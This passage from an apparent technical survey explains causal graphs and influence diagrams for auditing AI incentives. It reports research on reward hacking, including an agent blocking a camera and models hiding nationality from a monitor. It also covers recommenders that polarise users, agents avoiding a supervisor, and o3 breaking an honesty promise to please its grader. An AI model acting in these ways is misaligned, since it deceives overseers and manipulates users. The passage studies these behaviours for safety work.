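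A double-headed arrow usually represents an unmeasured common cause. If there is one between F and H, no formula can recover the filter's exact effect from these logs without further assumptions. In some other graphs the effect is still recoverable, and Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds a formula whenever the graph permits one. The auditor can therefore ask the company what else influenced the decision to turn the filter on, and can work out in advance how much depends on the answer. Switching the filter on and off at random would also solve the problem, because the older safeguard could no longer influence when the filter ran.

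The graph must also have no cycles, and "turning the filter on" must have one definite meaning. If more harm this week leads a company to use the filter more next week, the graph needs separate variables for each week to avoid a cycle. Some researchers allow cycles instead. *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs* (2013) extends d-separation, faithfulness and Markov equivalence to graphs with cycles.

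### Would this incident have happened anyway?

A **counterfactual** question asks what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues use a bet to show how this differs from an intervention. A player wins $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. Intervening to change the player's choice from tails to heads doesn't affect the expected winnings. But if the player chose heads and lost, choosing tails would have won $10,000.

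A causal graph does not contain enough information to answer such questions. They need a **structural causal model**, which has four parts:

- the variables in the graph;
- a background factor for each variable, which stands for everything that the graph leaves out;
- a function for each variable, which fixes its value from its parents and its background factor;
- a probability distribution over the background factors.

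All the chance in the model comes from the background factors, so fixing their values fixes the value of every other variable. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions alone. To answer a counterfactual question, the auditor uses the observed events to learn about the background factors, makes the intervention, and recalculates with the same background factors.

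Suppose a high-risk request has caused harm while the filter was on, and the auditor wants to know whether the filter was to blame. Let the background factor for harm, u, be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Here are two possible functions for high-risk requests:

| | Harm with the filter on | Harm with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| The filter only prevents harm | u is below 0.10 | u is below 0.20 |
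| The filter prevents some harm and causes some | u is below 0.10 | u is above 0.80 |

Both functions give a harm rate of 10% with the filter and 20% without it. They have the same graph and would produce the same logs and the same results in any randomised trial. Since the request caused harm with the filter on, u must be below 0.10. If the filter only prevents harm, the request would also have caused harm without it. Under the other function, the request would have caused no harm without the filter, perhaps because the filter rewrote a safe answer as a dangerous one.

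More data of the same kind cannot settle this, because nobody can observe one request both with and without the filter. The auditor has to know something about how the filter works. For example, if the filter can only block answers, it may be reasonable to assume that it never causes harm, in which case the incident would have happened without the filter too.

Structural causal models often also assume that the background factors are all independent of each other. Wang and colleagues show that this assumption is strong. In a model with three yes-or-no variables, such as risk, filter and harm, describing every actual and hypothetical outcome takes 127 numbers. Assuming that the filter and harm have no unmeasured common cause reduces this to 123 and is already enough to calculate the filter's average effect. Assuming independent background factors reduces it to 19. Most of the extra restrictions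 relate outcomes under incompatible conditions, so not even a randomised trial can test them. Everitt and colleagues, who add decision and utility nodes to these models, also assume independent background factors.

### Causal networks and fault trees

Safety engineers trace failures to their causes with a standard diagram called a **fault tree**. The engineer starts with a failure of the whole system and works back through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a broken sensor. Each basic event is either true or false, and the usual calculations assume that these events are independent.

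*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable. Its example is a self-driving car's object detection system, which has two sensors, each with its own software, and a final step that combines their results. The failure it analyzes is missing an object that is present. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other has trouble with heavy traffic and long distances.

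These four conditions are independent in their fault tree, but in their causal network, heavy traffic and small size both make an object more likely to be hidden, or *occluded*. Each condition in the network can also have several levels, and the gates are imperfect. For instance, when both sensors miss an object, the system misses it only 95% of the time.

The comparison uses three measures. Birnbaum importance is the change in the probability of failure for a small change in the probability of a condition. Risk reduction worth is the failure rate divided by the rate *observed* when the condition is at its normal level. Gansch and colleagues introduce an interventional version of risk reduction worth, which divides the failure rate by the rate that would result from *setting* the condition to that level.

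| Condition | Birnbaum importance in the fault tree (× 10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum importance in the causal network (× 10⁻⁴) | Risk reduction from observing, causal network | Risk reduction from setting, causal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 3.78 | 3.12 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Traffic density | 2.94 | 3.35 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Object distance | 3.92 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

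Occlusion has the third-highest Birnbaum importance in the fault tree and the highest in the causal network. Part of that rise is misleading because heavy traffic causes both occlusion and failures of the other sensor. As the last two columns show, failures are 2.49 times rarer than average when nothing hides the object, but preventing all occlusion would make them only 1.97 times rarer. For the other three conditions, the two figures are the same because nothing else in the graph influences those conditions. For the same reason, engineers can interpret a fault tree's measures causally when its basic events really are independent.

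A smaller example in the same work shows how the mistake could affect a design. A camera misses fewer objects when they are brightly lit, but bright light is also more common in sunny weather, when the camera works better anyway. A designer who relied on this correlation might add software to brighten the pictures, which would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Aiming for medium brightness, the level chosen using the causal analysis, would lower it to 5.39%.

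Gansch and colleagues drew the causal graphs themselves and made up the probabilities in both examples. They say that the method still needs testing on data from a real system. Their results show that the two methods can give different answers about what to fix, but not how often this would happen with a real car, or which answer would be right if the engineers had drawn the wrong arrows.

The causal network can also divide an effect between routes. About 82% of the effect of heavy traffic on failures runs directly through the sensor that has trouble with traffic, and about 2% runs through occlusion and the other sensor. Most of the rest arises when both sensors are affected at once. These figures are counterfactual because they describe a situation in which traffic is heavy for one sensor and light for the other. No ordinary road test could produce that situation, but engineers could approximate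 it in a simulator by showing each sensor a different scene.

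## Influence diagrams and the incentives of an AI system

A causal graph shows what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. An influence diagram also shows which variables an AI system sets, what information it has when it sets them and what objective it is optimising, all of which an auditor has to know to predict what the system will do.

In an influence diagram, chance nodes are usually ovals, decision nodes squares and utility nodes diamonds. The arrows into a decision are **information links**, which show what the decision-maker knows. A **policy** is a rule that picks a decision for each combination of values the decision-maker might observe. An optimal policy gives the highest expected total utility.

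*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of an agent that turns a sprinkler on or off and gets a utility of 1 if the grass is healthy. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off, so the optimal policy is to turn it on, which gives an expected utility of 0.9.

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a machine learning system will behave, given its objective and environment.

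### How influence diagrams became causal

In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016) recall that causality was long "taboo" among decision analysts, even though much of their work depended on it. An ordinary influence diagram does represent the effects of decisions, since, as Carey points out, its probabilities describe what follows from choosing a policy. But it does not represent what would happen if someone intervened on a chance node.

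*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman, 2013) introduced causal influence diagrams to correct part of this problem. The name now usually refers to the stricter version that Everitt and colleagues use, in which every arrow except the information links represents a causal influence. Heckerman's version requires only that everything the decision affects lies downstream of it.

A simplified recommender shows why the difference matters. Suppose the choice of posts completely determines a user's opinion, and the opinion completely determines the clicks. The correct diagram is posts → opinion → clicks. Now suppose someone instead draws one arrow from posts to opinion and another from posts to clicks, with none between opinion and clicks. Both diagrams are causal in the older sense, and they give the same probabilities for every policy, so no amount of data on what happens under different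 policies would reveal the error in the second. But only the first shows that the recommender gets its clicks by changing the user's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues add functions to the diagram to define incentives exactly. Their **structural causal influence model** (SCIM, pronounced "skim") is a structural causal model in which the decision has no function. A policy supplies the missing function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. They credit the idea to Dawid, who had called such a model a functional influence diagram. An older format, Howard canonical form, allows counterfactual questions only about variables downstream of a decision.

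### Four incentive concepts

An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. An optimal agent can ignore such an observation. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the diagram's **minimal reduction**, which two of the tests below use.

| Concept | What it means for a variable X | The diagram allows it exactly when |
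|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could get more utility by observing X before it decides | X is requisite once the diagram has a link from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X would change the decision in some circumstances | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could get more utility if it could also choose how X is determined | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
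| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the agent gains or loses utility through its decision's influence on X | The diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

These tests apply to diagrams with one decision. Value of information makes sense only for variables that are not downstream of that decision, because the agent cannot observe the result of its choice before choosing.

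Value of control and instrumental control incentives are easy to confuse. To explain value of control, Shachter and Heckerman imagine a decision-maker paying a wizard to control an uncertain variable. The wizard can control anything, so even the opinions users held before they saw any posts can have value of control for a recommender. But the recommender itself cannot influence those opinions, so they cannot have an instrumental control incentive.

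Control can also be valuable because it improves the agent's information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a step count. The count has no value to the agent if it is fixed at one number, but the agent may gain from changing how the count responds to its causes if that makes the count more informative.

### The grade predictor

In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's decision is the predicted grade, its utility is accuracy, and it observes each applicant's gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences their grade. They also assume that gender influences only the model's input.

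Gender is nonrequisite because, given the school, it has no further connection to the grade. The school is requisite, so the minimal reduction keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the model.

For example, suppose that half the applicants attend North School, where 80% get a high grade, and half attend South School, where 40% do. The best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone from North and a low one for everyone from South, which is right 70% of the time. If an applicant's race had been different, they might have gone to the other school and received the other prediction. A decision that would change with the applicant's race in this way is *counterfactually unfair*. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to race exactly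 when there is a response incentive on race.

They suggest removing the model's access to the high school. In the numerical example, the best remaining policy is to predict a high grade for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. The response incentive disappears, but race now has value of information. If 90% of one racial group attend North and 90% of an equally large second group attend South, a model given applicants' race would be right 66% of the time. Developers would therefore have to check that no other input, such as a postcode, reveals an applicant's race. In the original design, race had no value of information because the model already had the school as an input, so checking only for value of information would have missed the unfairness.

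The absence of a response incentive also guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. Other optimal policies might not. Suppose applicants from a third school are equally likely to get a high or a low grade. A model could predict high grades for the men and low grades for the women without losing any accuracy, so this policy would be optimal but unfair.

Designers sometimes want a response incentive. For example, an AI system should respond to an instruction to shut down. The diagram can show that an optimal system has no incentive to respond to the instruction, but it cannot show that the system has one, because a path makes the incentive possible without guaranteeing it.

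### The recommender with numbers

Consider a recommender that shows a politically moderate user either mild or polarising posts. Mild posts leave the user moderate, and polarising posts make them extreme. The utility is the click rate, which depends on both the posts and the user's opinion:

| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild posts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Polarising posts | 0.4 | 0.7 |

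If the recommender shows mild posts, the user stays moderate and the click rate is 0.5. If it shows polarising posts, the user becomes extreme and the rate is 0.7. The optimal policy is therefore to show polarising posts.

The auditor tests for an instrumental control incentive by keeping the optimal decision but giving the user the opinion they would have had under a different decision. A moderate user clicks polarising posts at a rate of 0.4. This rate differs from 0.7, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

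The recommender shows polarising posts only because they change the user's opinion. If that opinion stayed moderate, switching from mild to polarising posts would lower the click rate by 0.1. The change in opinion raises the rate by 0.3, so the switch increases it by 0.2 in total.

In symbols, an instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

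Here U is the total utility, X_d is the value X would have had if the decision had been d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X took that value while the agent still followed its policy. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes explicit that the inequality has to hold for some alternative decision d and some set of observations that can occur.

Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The original user is moderate, so the reward is 0.5 for mild posts and 0.4 for polarising ones, and the recommender now shows mild posts. Showing polarising posts would still make the user extreme, but this would not increase the reward, because the path from opinion to reward no longer exists.

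The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the developers trained the prediction model on people who had already become extreme, it would predict rates of 0.3 for mild posts and 0.7 for polarising ones, and the recommender would go back to recommending polarising posts. If the recommender's earlier decisions had made those people extreme, the correct diagram would include a path from those decisions through users' opinions to its later rewards. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how users respond to each post when it is offered individually.

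### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

The test for an instrumental control incentive on X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, then either no directed path runs from the decision to X or none runs from X to a utility node, because two such paths could be joined.

Now fix all the background factors, so that each variable has a definite value under the agent's policy.

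- If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision cannot change X. X_d is then the value that X has anyway, and setting X to that value leaves the utility unchanged.
- If no path leads from X to a utility node, the utility does not depend on X. It stays the same whatever value X takes, including X_d.

In both cases U(X_d) = U for every setting of the background factors, so the two averages are equal and there is no instrumental control incentive. The proof does not use the sizes of the effects, or even the assumption that the policy is optimal.

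Everitt and colleagues prove the converse by constructing, for any diagram with such a path, a compatible model in which the incentive exists. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 makes the utility 0, so the incentive exists.

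Everitt and colleagues call their tests "sound" because they never rule out an incentive that is present, and "complete" because they rule one out whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so. "Sound" here describes only the test, so a safety argument that uses a sound test may still have false premises.

If the diagram is right, an auditor who finds no path can therefore rule out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but finding a path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce it. For example, if moderate and extreme users both clicked mild posts at a rate of 0.5 and polarising posts at 0.4, the original diagram would still be correct, but the recommender would have no incentive to influence anyone's opinion. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

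Even when the incentive is present, the agent may gain by leaving X alone. Suppose extreme users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.45 instead of 0.7, and the other rates are as in the table. The recommender now does best by showing mild posts, which have a click rate of 0.5. If the user had the extreme opinion that polarising posts would have produced, the click rate on mild posts would fall to 0.3, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though the optimal policy keeps the user moderate.

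An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and proves that the same path test applies to it. Even so, the two may not coincide once the diagram has numbers. Under what Carey calls additive intent, the recommender intends to change the user's opinion if mild posts would do at least as well as polarising ones once the user was guaranteed to become extreme. With the original click rates, this intent is absent, because extreme users click mild posts at a rate of only 0.3. Under Carey's other definition, subtractive intent, the recommender intends the change if polarising posts would do no better than mild ones without changing the user's opinion. This intent is present, because polarising posts would then get a click rate of 0.4, against 0.5 for mild ones. An auditor who reports that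 a system does not "intend" to manipulate users should say which definition the report uses.

### Side effects and other limits

An instrumental control incentive concerns only influence that affects the agent's utility. Suppose moderate users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The redesigned recommender will show polarising posts, because the original user would click them more often than mild ones. The user will become extreme as a side effect, although the recommender has no incentive to change their opinion.

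Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It is present when every optimal policy can move X by more than a chosen amount from where a baseline policy would have left it. The diagram allows an impact incentive when both X and a utility node are downstream of the decision. The path tests therefore rule out an instrumental control incentive for the redesigned recommender, but not an impact incentive.

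One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when users' opinions move away from the baseline. This creates a new path from posts through opinions to the penalty, and so an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The designers intend this incentive, since the recommender gains by keeping opinions near the baseline. An auditor who treated every instrumental control incentive as a defect would reject the safeguard.

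The better remedy depends on what the designers want. Carey observes that a recommender with a penalty might suppress content from external political campaigns to keep users from becoming more extreme. Removing the path from opinions to reward would let users' opinions change for other reasons, which may be better if people are discovering new interests.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, so it cannot help an auditor choose between two designs that both allow the incentive. The method also requires knowing the causal structure in advance, although developers often know part of it because they designed the objective and the system's inputs. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in the diagrams.

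Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning. This method estimates the reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the auditor treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the diagram has a path from the action through the next state of the world to the reward, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on that state.

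But the auditor could instead define the agent as only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent's utility is then the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state becomes a side effect. The incentive disappears from the diagram although the system hasn't changed, and the system's influence on the world may be just as harmful. A developer who wanted to show that a system had no dangerous incentive could choose the second diagram, and all its arrows would be correct.

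### Several decisions and several agents

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. In Carey's example, an agent sets two dials on a lock that opens at 9-9. If it sets the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. If it sets the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

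An auditor can therefore ask whether an incentive exists under all policies for the other decisions or only under some, and can limit either question to optimal policies. Carey shows that one test can rule out the incentive in all these cases. The auditor treats the other decisions as chance nodes and applies the single-decision test, which rules out the incentive if the required path is missing.

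Value of information is more complicated because agents can forget. A diagram is **soluble** if, roughly, the agent never forgets anything that would still be useful for a later decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete test for these diagrams. The test removes useless ("nonrequisite") links one at a time, since removing one can make another useless. It excludes an agent's memory of its own earlier decisions, because an agent that has settled on its first choice in advance gains nothing from observing it later, even if that memory looks useful in the diagram.

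The theory is unfinished for insoluble diagrams, which could describe an assistant that loses its memory between two sessions of the same task. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) proved that some of the conditions in the strongest existing test are necessary, but the necessity of the others remains unproven. If the test fails to rule out that an observation is useful, the test may be too weak.

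Researchers model several agents with **causal games**, which are causal influence diagrams that assign each decision and utility to a particular agent. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams were the first to combine Pearl's approach to causation with game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) developed these into causal games. An auditor usually looks for a Nash equilibrium rather than one optimal policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others.

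A single information link can change which equilibrium is credible. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a defender who threatens to retaliate against an adversary. The defender either means it or is bluffing, and the adversary either attacks or does not. These are their utilities:

| | Adversary attacks | Adversary does not attack |
|---|---|---|
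| Defender will retaliate | −1,000 for both | Defender 1, adversary −1 |
| Defender is bluffing | Defender −1, adversary 1 | 0 for both |

If neither side sees the other's choice, there are two equilibria without randomisation: the defender commits and the adversary holds back, or the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks. Adding an information link from the defender's choice to the adversary's lets the adversary see whether the commitment is real. The adversary then does best to hold back if it is real and to attack if it is a bluff. The defender can predict both responses, so it commits.

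Other agents can also weaken the guarantee that a missing path gives. Carey warns that if another agent observes a system's policy and responds to it, the policy may have effects along paths missing from the original graph. For example, people who write political posts might learn what a recommender favours and change what they write. A diagram that treated their posts as an ordinary chance node, with no arrow from the recommender, would not show any incentive that depends on this response.

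### Alignment proposals redrawn as diagrams

Fixed rules make diagrams of different systems easier to compare. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redraws some of the main proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence in this notation. The table applies the path test to five of the designs it covers.

| Design | Source of the reward | Result of the path test |
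|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward function that the agent can alter | The reward function as it stands at each step | Allows an incentive to alter the reward function |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The current reward function, applied to simulated futures | Allows no incentive to alter later reward functions |
| Reward modelling | A model trained on human feedback about the agent's behaviour | Allows an incentive to influence the feedback |
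| Counterfactual oracle, which answers questions | Whether the answer would have been right if nobody had read it | Allows no incentive to make the answer come true |
| Debate between two AI systems | A person's judgement of who won | Allows an incentive to influence the judgement |

The oracle addresses the problem of self-fulfilling predictions in ordinary prediction systems. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, investors may abandon the company and make the prediction true. A system rewarded for accuracy would gain from causing the collapse. Rewarding it instead for predicting what would have happened if nobody had read its answer removes the path from the answer to the reward that runs through the real world.

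In debate, each system is rewarded for convincing the user, so the design gives it an incentive to influence the user's judgement. Whether this is safe depends on whether true arguments are more convincing than false ones, which the diagram does not show. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that debate gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in a proposal but does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

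The diagrams also show how reward modelling differs from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In reward modelling, a person's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback they give. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent works alongside a person and infers their preferences from their actions, but the preferences themselves determine the reward. Misleading feedback can therefore increase the reward in the first design, but in the second it can only affect what the agent and the person do.

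All these diagrams treat an AI system as an agent that maximises a utility. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call that utility "a kind of fiction", since a trained system may no longer receive any reward. They defend the assumption as a way to predict behaviour, but say it hides problems such as limited reasoning ability and inputs designed to trick the system. The assumption also fits poorly when many AI services work together without a common objective.

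Researchers continue to apply causal influence diagrams to new problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a diagram of its own task before acting and revises it as it learns more. Outsiders can check this diagram, but it is still the model's own account of its decision.

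### Deciding where the utility arrows go

The path tests depend heavily on which variables have arrows into a utility node. For a trained system, developers can often identify these variables from the reward they programmed. When a diagram represents what people value, its author has had to choose them by judgement.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for these arrows. In an ordinary causal graph, a variable is independent of its non-descendants once we know its parents. Vassend's condition reverses the direction, so that a variable's further contribution to value is independent of its non-ancestors once we know its children, meaning its direct effects.

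The contribution of x given y is the difference that x makes to the total:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

In Vassend's example, a doctor considers giving a patient an antibiotic, which may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Once the doctor assumes that the reaction will or will not happen, knowing about the risk factor should not change the value of giving the drug. If researchers discovered that the risk factor did not cause the reaction, it should be irrelevant to that value even without this assumption.

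The rule applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. If the doctor's graph left out the adverse reaction, the drug's value would still depend on the risk factor, but no route in the graph would explain why.

When the condition holds, total value is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its children. Vassend uses this to construct influence diagrams automatically. Each variable that contributes value of its own gets a utility node, with arrows from the variable and its children. This can greatly reduce the number of values someone has to assess. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three children each, the number is at most 320, compared with more than a million if they assessed every combination of the variables.

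If the recommender's designers cared about users' opinions for their own sake, the procedure would give those opinions a separate utility node. The diagram would then have a path from posts through opinions to utility, so it would again allow an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Whether that was acceptable would depend on which opinions the designers had decided to value.

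## Whether the diagram matches the trained system

If a diagram has no path from a recommender's posts through its users' opinions to its reward, an optimal recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. This theorem applies to a company's deployed program only if the program pursues the reward in the diagram, if "opinion" refers to something definite, and if variables with no arrow between them in the diagram don't directly influence each other in reality. An auditor has to check these conditions separately, because no single test covers them all.

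### A training method designed from a diagram

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal influence diagram to justify a training method, then trains agents to see whether the method works. The method is meant to prevent **reward hacking**, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It is aimed mainly at multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one, because people may not recognise such a plan.

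An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise the reward at each step plus the rewards it expects at all later steps. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

Rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

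According to the theorem in *MONA*, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one on the current state, on Rᵢ and on Aᵢ, but not on any later state or reward, because nothing later affects Rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The theorem uses the term "control incentive" loosely. The agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on the current state, because it sees that state before it acts and so cannot change it. "Value of control" fits better and matches the informal explanation in *MONA* that the agent "could achieve a higher utility by controlling X directly". The MONA agent has neither an instrumental control incentive nor value of control for later states.

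Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and the third was a simple grid.

| Task | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy | High measured reward, but poor code according to better tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
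| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text alone | Hint at the nationality in the new text | Scores higher than is possible without knowing the nationality | Scores about as high as is possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In each comparison, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action. On the grid, each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an ordinary agent that blocks the camera loses a few hundredths of a point and gains almost a whole point. A MONA agent gets no credit for that later gain when it blocks the camera.

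In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, but it matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to evade the monitor by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality caused the decisions by changing it on each application and leaving everything else the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

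They also tested an arrow that the MONA diagram leaves out. The theorem assumes that the overseer's approval does not depend on what the action leads to. In one version of the loan task, they based approval on the outcome of a decision by a second, fixed model instead of on the overseer's opinion. This created a path from the summary through that decision to the approval, and the hack returned. The agent learned to reveal the applicant's nationality to the second model through the tone of its summaries. An auditor of a MONA system therefore needs to find out what information the overseer uses when approving an action.

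Even with the right diagram, MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand, such as move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

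They add that MONA removes an incentive created by reinforcement learning but does not guarantee that the trained model avoids multi-step hacks. A model could have acquired a tendency toward such hacks from another part of its training.

### The same reward, different agents

The choice of learning algorithm also affects what an agent pursues. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose supervisor sometimes replaces their chosen action. They found that some common algorithms ignore these changes, while others avoid, to varying degrees, those that reduce their reward.

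Suppose a supervisor stops a delivery robot whenever it takes a shortcut across a road. Q-learning estimates the value of each action the robot carries out, on the basis that the robot will be free to take the best action afterwards. The robot therefore learns to behave as if there were no supervisor, and makes no effort to avoid being stopped. An evolutionary algorithm tries many complete policies and keeps those that collect the most reward, so it will keep a policy of crossing where the supervisor cannot see if that policy earns more.

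A diagram with total reward as the utility correctly describes the second robot but not the first. An auditor can often tell from the learning algorithm which kind of robot to expect, and can check by putting the robot in a simulation where it could avoid the supervisor by giving up a little reward.

### Whether training produces reward-seekers

A large language model goes through several kinds of training, so its algorithm alone does not determine which utility node to draw. The node could represent what the developer wants, what users want, or what is rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. All three usually favour the same behaviour, so an auditor cannot distinguish them by observing the model in ordinary use.

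Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader favours one behaviour and the developer favours its opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure compares how often the copies show a behaviour f:

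gap = R(grader favours f, developer opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, developer favours f),

where R is the rate of f. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader. For most of their results, they converted the rates to log-odds first, so that a behaviour that was already very common or very rare could still show a large gap.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

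| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little. The method gave the right answer for three models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a known authority. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. A version trained to cheat on tests followed the grader more closely than the unmodified model did, with an average shift in behaviour of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

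But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) did not find the effect when trying to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. Both results could be right, since the models differ in many ways besides the amount of reinforcement learning.

Theoretical work offers some reasons to expect reward-seeking from certain kinds of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to track how common a trait becomes. In a simple process that copies each response in proportion to its reward, the equation is

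change in the share with the trait = cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's responses involve thinking about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of responses that involve thinking about the grader rises from 50% to 60%. The share can rise even if thinking about the grader isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking* reports a toy experiment in which a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was correlated with the quality that was rewarded. A trait that no response displayed could not spread.

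*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, it can dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect more reward-seeking as companies scale up reinforcement learning, because aiming for what the grader rewards works in many environments.

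The grader's score is only one possible alternative to the intended utility. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. An auditor who suspects reward-seeking can draw one diagram with the grader's score as the utility and another with the intended goal, then use a contrastive test to see which predicts the model's behaviour. The test should use the kind of task the model will do in practice. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they tested, and note that a model may think about graders in one setting but not in another.

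### When a node can be set in more than one way

Suppose the utility is right. The diagram can still fail if one of its other nodes does not stand for a single, definite thing.

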